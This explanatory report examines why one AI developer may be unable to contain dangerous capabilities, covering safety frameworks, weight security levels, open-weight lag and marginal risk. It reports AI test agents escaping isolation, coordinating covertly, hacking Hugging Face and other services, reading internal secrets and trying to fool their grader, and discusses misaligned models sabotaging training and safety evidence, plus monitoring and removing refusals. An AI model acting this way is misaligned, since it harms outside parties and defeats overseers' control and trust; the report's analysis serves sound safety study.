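# Why one AI developer may be unable to contain the most dangerous capabilities, and the case for common standards

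## What does it mean to contain a dangerous AI capability, and what is the claim?

Several companies that build the most capable AI models say that no company acting alone can contain the most dangerous abilities those models may acquire, and many researchers agree. They usually conclude that developers need common standards and someone outside the companies to check that developers follow them. Critics see this argument as an excuse, or as an attempt by the leading firms to write their own rules. The dispute is hard to follow without defining some terms, especially "contain", which people use for three different jobs.

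A *frontier developer* is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. Training is a very large computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the model does its work well. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's rules. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet, where they can monitor what customers do and cut them off. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the files, so anyone can download, modify and run them, and nobody can recall them.

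A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, including security around the weights, limits on use, monitoring, and delay. Heavy safeguards cost money and take time, so developers tie them to *capability thresholds*, stated levels of ability that call for stronger protection. A developer's published policy linking thresholds to safeguards is its *frontier safety framework*. The survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the chip maker NVIDIA. Terms vary by company. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) describes as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. These policies mostly exclude everyday harms. Google's *Frontier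 Safety Framework*, for example, concentrates on "possible severe risks", and the company's other rules cover the rest.

The frameworks share a conditional promise. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its own framework, it gave the example that if a model has biological skills that could help someone make a weapon, the company should bring in stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the weights. Anthropic acted on this promise in May 2025, when it introduced protections that included classifiers, which screen users' inputs and the model's answers and block dangerous content. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It replaced that commitment in February 2026, citing a version of the argument this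 report examines.

### The thresholds that recur

Many frameworks cover much the same dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has some of the most exact wording, sets two separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

The lower of the two thresholds concerns weapons that already exist. A system crosses it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The fear is that one motivated person with a model could do what used to take a team of experts, and a great many people have science degrees. The higher threshold concerns *novel* weapons, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The imagined user is a team that has millions of dollars and recent doctorates from leading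 universities, but lacks one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could take the design from start to finish. A model crosses this threshold when it can replace that specialist. Anthropic regards the scarcity of these specialists as the main barrier to such weapons today.

Cyberattack has no row in Anthropic's table, but it is one of three categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement. OpenAI includes it because the skills that help defenders protect vulnerable systems also enable large-scale attacks. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

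A *misaligned* system is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. A system meets Anthropic's threshold for misalignment in high-stakes settings if people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies. A model used there might tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether the model is safe. The threat is hard to rule out because that evidence may be unreliable.

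*Automated AI R&D* means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. People fear it because it could lead to all the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic reaches the threshold in its policy if either its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms together normally produced a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled pace would produce a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

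Anthropic has already declared this last threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's securities filing of 10 November 2026, which bases the declaration on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold by itself. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold as early as July, while agreeing that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The disagreement is a mild example of how hard these thresholds are to measure. Even so, containment can no longer be treated as a question for the far future.

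### Three meanings of "contain"

Containing a model can mean keeping people from misusing or stealing it, or keeping the model from acting against its operators' wishes. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misuse from misalignment by the source of the harm. In misuse, a person has bad intentions and the system may work exactly as its designers meant, whereas in misalignment the people mean well and the system itself causes the harm.

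The two jobs need different tools. Filters, checks on customers and guarded servers deal with the misuser and the thief. Against a misaligned model a developer needs careful training, monitoring of what the model does inside the company, and limits on what it can reach. Success at one job does not carry over to the other. The best lock in the world around the weights will not stop a model that is already at work behind the lock, and a thief can modify a well-behaved model after stealing it. An incident in the summer of 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows the second kind of failure. As Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes it, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task, and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. No thief or malicious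 customer comes into this account. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and so a rival of the company concerned, but he adds that similar if milder incidents have happened across the industry, at Anthropic too.)

The third meaning, keeping the capability itself out of the world, is much more demanding. Another developer with enough computing power and skill can train a model that has the same capability without stealing anything. So a company might guard its weights perfectly and run a model that never misbehaves, and still fail in this third sense when a competitor sells the capability without filters or publishes it in an open-weight model. The company has arguably failed already by training its own model. One firm can only refrain from training such a model and hope that others do the same.

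Few people in the argument want the third kind of containment in its pure form, at least for every capability. Defenders, for example, want models that are good at finding security holes. The usual, weaker aim is that nobody should hold a dangerous capability without safeguards, or that the world should have time to prepare before many people hold it. A company controls its own filters and locks, but even this weaker aim depends on what others do. So a developer that says "we cannot contain this alone" may be right in the third sense and still owe a full account of what it is doing about the first two.

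### The claim in three premises

The argument for common standards rests on three premises that are easy to confuse, but a reader can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

**Some safeguards exceed a company's means.** This premise concerns only the higher thresholds, where the likely thief is a state, because Anthropic reports that it put its 2025 protections in place alone and at reasonable cost. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, whose report on protecting model weights describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. The premise would be false if a company could build or buy such protection itself, or if weaker protection were enough against the attackers it actually faces. Even if the premise is true, it gives a company a reason to ask its government for help,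 but not yet a reason to want the same rules for its competitors.

**Total risk depends on every developer.** This is the second premise. If several companies have models that could help make a weapon, a would-be attacker can use the one with the weakest safeguards. The premise would be false if one developer were so far ahead that nobody else would reach the threshold for years, or if defences outside AI, such as vaccines or well-maintained software, stopped the harm whichever model the attacker used. Each developer's conduct still matters, because one careless developer can do great damage however careful the rest are. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools. It can be small even when the absolute risk is large, and Anthropic's policy commits the company to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its own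 marginal contribution is limited.

**Restraint by one developer may harm that developer and achieve little.** This kind of problem is called a *collective-action problem*. Everyone would gain if all held back, but each has a reason not to do so alone. At a seated concert, for example, if the front rows stand to see better, the rows behind must stand to see at all. Soon everyone is standing with the same view as before, though all would prefer to sit. Anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage, and the others stay standing.

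Anthropic explicitly applies the idea to AI in its policy. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the same passage that this situation has not yet arisen. The forecast could be wrong in two ways. Restraint might not set the developer back much, for instance because it has a long lead or the delay is short, or other developers might show the same restraint.

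Amodei himself argues for the second possibility. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice leads others to follow. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. There is other evidence for this effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks broadly like Anthropic's after Anthropic published the first. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said OpenAI would admit them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

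These examples count against the premise to some extent, but they all require fairly little of a company. Publishing a policy or letting in an assessor does not oblige it to hold back a product it could sell. Even here, Zvi Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. *Pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safeguards can keep up, without stopping development, would require much more. In Amodei's own plan, embedded evaluators are the step he thinks one company can take by itself. Limits on the rate of progress come in a second step, which needs industry coordination and government support, and a third step needs agreement between states. The premise may well be true of delay but not of openness, in which case it makes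 sense to ask whether it holds for each safeguard separately.

If all three premises hold, one company's efforts are not enough, and rules binding on everyone could achieve something that a single company's promise cannot. The premises do not show that a company may go ahead with a dangerous model because others would build it anyway. That conclusion needs a further argument about what good the company does by staying in the race, which the company is poorly placed to judge. Nor do the premises show that the companies should write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and sees this as a reason to stop entrusting him with so much power.

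## Which protections are beyond the means of one company?

The first premise, that some safeguards exceed a company's means, mainly concerns protecting model weights from theft. Most people who discuss it use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report that draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

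| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage of the weights, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
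| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a network cut off from the outside world, eight layers |

The same state may well be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5. SL4 is meant to stop the kind of operation that the state can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 is meant to stop one in which stealing these particular weights is a top priority.

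RAND also counted 38 *attack vectors*, or ways to get at the weights, which range from stolen passwords to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Defending against one doesn't protect a developer from the others, since an employee can take a bribe even if the software is flawless. Eight of the vectors are probably feasible for states but not for criminals, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against them.

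In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" because it required specialised hardware that did not yet exist. RAND believed that nobody could use products then on the market to defend an *internet-connected* system against a determined and capable state. SL5 therefore takes the weights off the network except where customers are using the model, and developers needed the new hardware for that exception. People had a fair idea of what to build, since RAND had deliberately left out any measure that called for novel research.

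The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If SL3 is enough, a company can manage alone, and if nothing is enough, even a government's help will not protect the weights. The premise therefore depends on the middle position, that SL5 would work but a company cannot reach it alone.

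Leading developers appear to be well short of SL5. In February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most were between SL2 and SL3. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart said most were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. Companies do not publish their level, so these are informed guesses, but they agree fairly well.

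Even the lower levels leave gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026. Nobody took any weights, but the contractors gained this access without the resources of a foreign intelligence service.

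### What a company lacks

The most detailed list of what is missing comes from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It is the first revision of a standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier developers. The attacker they have in mind is the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. (The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, according to RAND, so the figure is not fanciful.)

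The Task Force wants developers to have the option of operating at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, though it does not ask anyone to do so today. It also wants them to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to, so the first revision concentrates on things a company has to plan years ahead.

Buildings are the clearest example. Every machine with a network path to the protected models would be kept in rooms that meet much of the American government's standard for handling secret intelligence. These rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio leakage and no wireless devices, and at least two cleared people must always be present. The weights would be kept in an inner enclave at a single site, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. A rich company can build such rooms, though slowly. It may also have to change how it trains models, because training across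 several data centres might not work under that limit. An essay for IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank), whose author also co-wrote the RAND report, estimates that full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars and describes them as unlikely without government support.

Trusted chips are further from a developer's control, because most of the relevant design happens at another company. The standard calls for AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical access to the hardware. Current products do not meet this requirement. Part of the protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers generally do not plan for physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a customer has to press for them before the design is final. IFP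 also notes that the US government has so far chosen not to share some anti-tampering technology.

Vetting and monitoring staff is even harder for one company. The standard sorts employees into five tiers, with deeper checks and closer monitoring for those with more access to the model weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the closest a private employer can feasibly come to government clearance, and they leave open whether it is enough. If it is not, developers will need classified contracts, an information-sharing arrangement, or a new law.

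Counter-intelligence is also beyond the means of one company. A company cannot buy a list of the foreign services targeting it or the people they have approached. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to collect this information and to speed up clearances so that key people in the industry can see it. It also wants the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using methods that commercial testers cannot replicate.

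A company may be able to overcome some of these shortages with enough money. Sites are slow and expensive to build, and chips depend on suppliers who may respond to a large enough order. But governments control clearances and secret intelligence, and a company cannot buy them.

### Insights and insiders

The large size of model weights helps the defender. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the enclave lets out at most 1 megabyte per second. A thief would need at least 2 million seconds, or about 23 days of continuous transfer, which should give the defender time to notice.

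This does not work for *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. An insight can be a few lines of code or a remark over dinner. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, states that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years' worth of insights could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power.

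Insights are also scattered over laptops, shared documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors for them, and the experts they consulted rated the human ones as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. Employees sometimes also give insights away by saying too much at a conference. The main remedy the researchers propose is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only the part of the work they need. The first two levels of protection are close to ordinary good practice, and a company could probably reach the third and still be recognisable as a company. At the top two, an employer would restrict its researchers' travel and conversation and might again need the government's help, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still call the problem "not intractable".

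An insider with full access to the weights is a separate problem, because someone must always have access. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger, but they disagreed about how many people should have authorised access. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers use the weights without copying them makes this choice easier, as does a rule that two people must approve any sensitive operation. A company can adopt both by itself.

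Protecting a company from its own chief executive seems much harder. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. But a chief executive can usually dismiss the head of security. A serious defence would need somebody the chief executive cannot overrule, and a company does not get that simply by spending more on security.

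### The company's own agents

Developers also have to contain the models themselves. Thiergart argues that developers should treat AI systems as a new type of insider, one that may work with more autonomy than security teams have dealt with before. The SL5 standard recognises this danger, and many of its defences against spies would help, but its first revision contains no measures specific to misaligned models.

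The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best-documented case. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, to decide what safeguards they would need, and had turned off many of the usual safeguards for the test. The models ran as *agents* that could take actions with software tools over long periods. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted partly on OpenAI's premises, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

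Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this attempt was based on a check the agents had read about, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include. The attack did not improve their scores.

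The agents harmed other companies as well as OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account on another service. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that four services besides Hugging Face were affected. The agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems, though OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

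OpenAI may not have been able to prevent this. It had tested the isolated environment where the agents ran, but they escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about, so no company could have repaired them beforehand.

But OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. An internal team saw unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff let the test continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, after which the security team cleaned up and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know about the agents' message board or understand how much it mattered. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

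OpenAI also had a suitable safeguard that it did not use on these tests. It was already using software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but this estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. The decision to leave the tests unmonitored is harder to excuse. The tests also made trouble more likely, because 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

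On this evidence, the incident was mostly an avoidable failure of practice. OpenAI could not have closed every hole, but it could have watched the agents and stopped them. Other companies have had similar failures. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more incidents that METR has documented across the major AI companies. A weakness that every company shares may be one that none can fix, or it may come from a common bad habit. At least one case looks like the latter. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lieu, attributes Meta's incident to a misconfiguration by an outside testing company.

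Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". The breach supports his point about secrecy better than his point about a single company. His remedy is open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders, which is quite different from common limits on developers.

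OpenAI's next steps are useful evidence of what one company can do when it wants to. It quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. For its latest models intended for release, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold at the end of August. It extended the monitoring to all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitors use roughly 20 additional units of computing power for every 100 they monitor, and it describes the cost and delay to its research as great.

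Thiergart thinks no design can contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, and that strong containment only provides time to find something better. If so, indefinite containment is beyond governments as well as companies, and a common security standard would not make it possible. That would be a reason to delay building the system.

### Impossible alone, or too expensive while racing?

The incident fits a broader objection to the idea that some protections are beyond one company's means. A company can make itself much more secure by spending money, compartmentalising and working more slowly. When it says it can't protect itself alone, it may mean that the expense and delay would be too great while it is racing competitors.

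Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic before leading the non-profit Palisade Research, accepts that developers probably need government help to reach SL5, but he attributes most of the difficulty to cost. He said in 2024 that protecting weights requires no new fundamental science and called it one of the most tractable problems in AI safety. His rough guess was that SL5 would take a third of an AI company's budget. He also cited a RAND estimate that the research might take five years, until early 2029, which is close to the Task Force's target. A company that spent this much would be at a disadvantage against those that did not.

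Other sources give the objection some support, even where they want governments involved. Thiergart rejects the strict compartmentalisation of secret government programmes partly because the industry has to keep moving "at a competitive pace", which is a concern about competition rather than security. Thiergart also considers government clearance too slow for companies that employ many foreign engineers, but a company in less of a hurry could wait longer for it.

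Much of RAND's pessimism depended on the model being connected to the internet. A developer could keep its most dangerous model offline and give up the sales. This may be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because Thiergart and colleagues expect the main user of SL5 to be a company close to fully automated AI R&D, which would get more value from using a model internally than from selling access to it.

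The objection does not apply to legal authority to vet people, classified warnings or tests by a state's own hackers, which no company can buy. These are the clearest examples of protections beyond one company's means, but they give the least support to common standards because the company's own government would have to supply them.

By contrast, a developer can bear the cost alone, at least for a while, but competition gives it a reason not to. A rule that made every competitor bear the cost would remove that reason. IFP also points out that if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime, and most of the eventual harm would fall on other people. Even a developer with no competitors would therefore have too little reason to pay for SL5.

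## If one developer protects its own models, how much danger remains?

Even a developer that reached SL5 would protect only its own model from theft. The second premise is that total risk depends on every developer, because a capability that one company holds back soon becomes available through others. The remaining danger therefore depends on how fast capabilities spread and how careful the other developers are.

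### How a capability spreads

Of the ways a dangerous capability can spread, theft is the one a developer can do most to block. But a rival can also develop the capability independently or copy it by training on answers from the developer's model, and someone can publish an open-weight model that has it.

A rival can develop a dangerous capability without aiming for it. Every developer wants its models to be good at programming, and attacking software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, tracks the length of the tasks that the best models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length doubles every 4.7 months for cyber tasks. AISI derives a doubling time of 4.2 months for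 general software work from METR's data. The similarity of the two rates suggests that a developer that keeps up in programming will also get hacking ability.

Published research can help a latecomer too. In October 2026, AISI tested whether coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information, according to its *Blog*. If they can, restricting access to such a tool offers little protection once a paper has described it.

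As soon as a developer publicly releases a model's weights, the model's capabilities are beyond anyone's control. Anyone who has the weights can often easily undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Running the largest models is harder than downloading them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. Few people own that much hardware, but they can rent it. Almost any cloud provider can also sell access to an open-weight model, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

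A developer can copy a stronger model by sending it many questions, collecting the answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. This is called *distillation*. It doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so guarding them doesn't prevent it. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder notes that the weak cyberattack results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit the accusation. One plausible reason they fit is that Anthropic's filters block many answers about attacks, leaving a copier little to learn from. If so, one company's safeguards may also limit what a rival's model can do.

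### How long the lag lasts

AISI estimated the lag by finding the older *closed* model (one whose weights the developer keeps secret) that each new open-weight model matched. It compared the models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. Attacking the main network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

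AISI trusts the network comparison less because it has few networks to test on, and none has defenders who might notice the attack. It also did little to bring out the open-weight models' full capabilities, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, compared the general ability of open-weight and closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked back from the day its weights came out to find a closed model that already scored as well or better on a fixed set of benchmarks. Most of the lags were between 2 and 6 months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had overtaken it.

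It is less clear that the lag is shrinking. Raschka's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, was only 71 days. *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists an average general lag of about 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026. For cyber capability, Epoch's October 2026 estimate is 6 to 7 months, at the upper end of AISI's range. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private results may be more accurate, because developers can prepare a model for a public test, even unintentionally if the questions end up in its training data.

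All these estimates start from the day a closed model came out. Its developer will have had the capability for some time before then, so the time available to prepare may be longer than the lag. That extra time helps only if the developer tells someone or lets defenders use the model early.

### Two attempts at restraint

In April 2026 Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected defenders. OpenAI had a comparable model, GPT-5.5, the same month. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a network called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second network that no model had completed before, so Anthropic was ahead, but not by much. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to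 a joint assessment by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The testers had turned off the safeguards that the public versions of the leading American models have. For someone planning an attack, the date when an open-weight model caught up matters more. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, warned in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind.

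In July, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, it never achieved the most serious result, which is being able to run code of its choice on the target. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that when Anthropic ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also weakened the model's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities.

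Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous. It also chose the test, and Epoch's broader measure puts GLM-5.3 further behind. But an experiment by Epoch, described below, confirms that GLM-5.3 can build serious attacks. On this evidence, Anthropic's restriction gave it almost no lead in building attacks over its closest American rival, and a lead of about four months over a model that anyone could download and modify.

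Moonshot instead tried to limit the capability in an open-weight model. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in early November 2026. Such filtering may leave much of the ability in place, because a model that programs well already has many of the skills an attack requires.

Users may also be able to reverse the filtering. AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the effect did not necessarily survive *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Protein models are quite different from Kimi, so the result is only suggestive. Despite Moonshot's restraint, Kimi K3.1 Pro still had the highest score of any open-weight model in Raschka's comparison of general ability on 3 December.

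### An illustration with five developers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Each then has a 98% chance of avoiding one, so the chance that all five do is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. That leaves about a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe.

If one developer removes its risk entirely, the total falls only to 7.8%. If all five merely halve their risks, it falls to 4.9%. A moderate effort by everyone achieves far more than a perfect effort by one. The result changes if the developers are unequal:

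| Situation | Total yearly risk | One developer removes its risk | All halve their risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers at 2% each | 9.6% | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| One careless developer at 6%, four careful ones at 1% each | 9.7% | 3.9% if it is the careless one, 8.8% if it is a careful one | 4.9% |
| All at a yearly rate of 2%, but the leader is six months ahead | 5.9% | 4.0% if it is the leader | 3.0% |
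| Leader at 2%, more than a year ahead | 2.0% | 0% if it is the leader | 1.0% |

If one developer is careless, fixing that company alone reduces total risk more than halving the risk from every developer would. This is a good argument for a minimum standard, but a voluntary one may not work, because the careless developer is the least likely to adopt it. A leader that is more than a year ahead can remove all of the first year's risk by itself. With a six-month lead, it can remove only about a third of that risk, and less than a fifth in the following year, when all five developers have the capability. Most measured lags are closer to six months than to a year or more.

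The assumption of independence is reasonable for accidents with misaligned models, but much less so for misuse. Each developer's models are a separate source of accidents, though companies that train their models in similar ways may well have similar accidents. With misuse, if a careful developer improves its filters, an attacker can switch to a less careful developer's model, so the total danger hardly changes. One company's safeguards therefore probably help more against misalignment than the second premise suggests, and less against misuse than the table suggests.

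### Marginal risk and its trap

If attackers can use other developers' models, a developer may reasonably ask how much risk its own release would add, which is called marginal risk. If people can already download equally good help with an attack, withholding another such model prevents little harm and denies everyone else its benefits.

The answer depends heavily on what a developer compares its model with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success causes, then subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI.

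Here is an example with invented numbers. Without AI, 1,000 attempts a year succeed 1% of the time, and each success causes $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. A first model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%, which raises the expected damage to $30 million. A second developer then releases a slightly better model, which raises the success rate to 2.2% and the damage to $33 million. If five more developers each add the same amount, the damage reaches $48 million, and six of the seven developers can truthfully say that they each added only $3 million.

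The problem is even worse when two developers are about to release equally dangerous models. Each can argue that its own release adds no harm because the other's model will be available anyway, and each may be right that holding back alone would change nothing. But if both release, their two decisions together cause the whole increase in harm.

Comparing capabilities also leaves out price and access. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A model with no new abilities can still add risk if it makes an attack 45 times cheaper. Anterola and colleagues account for access by multiplying expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model the public can use through its developer's service, lower for one with restricted access, and potentially higher for an open-weight model.

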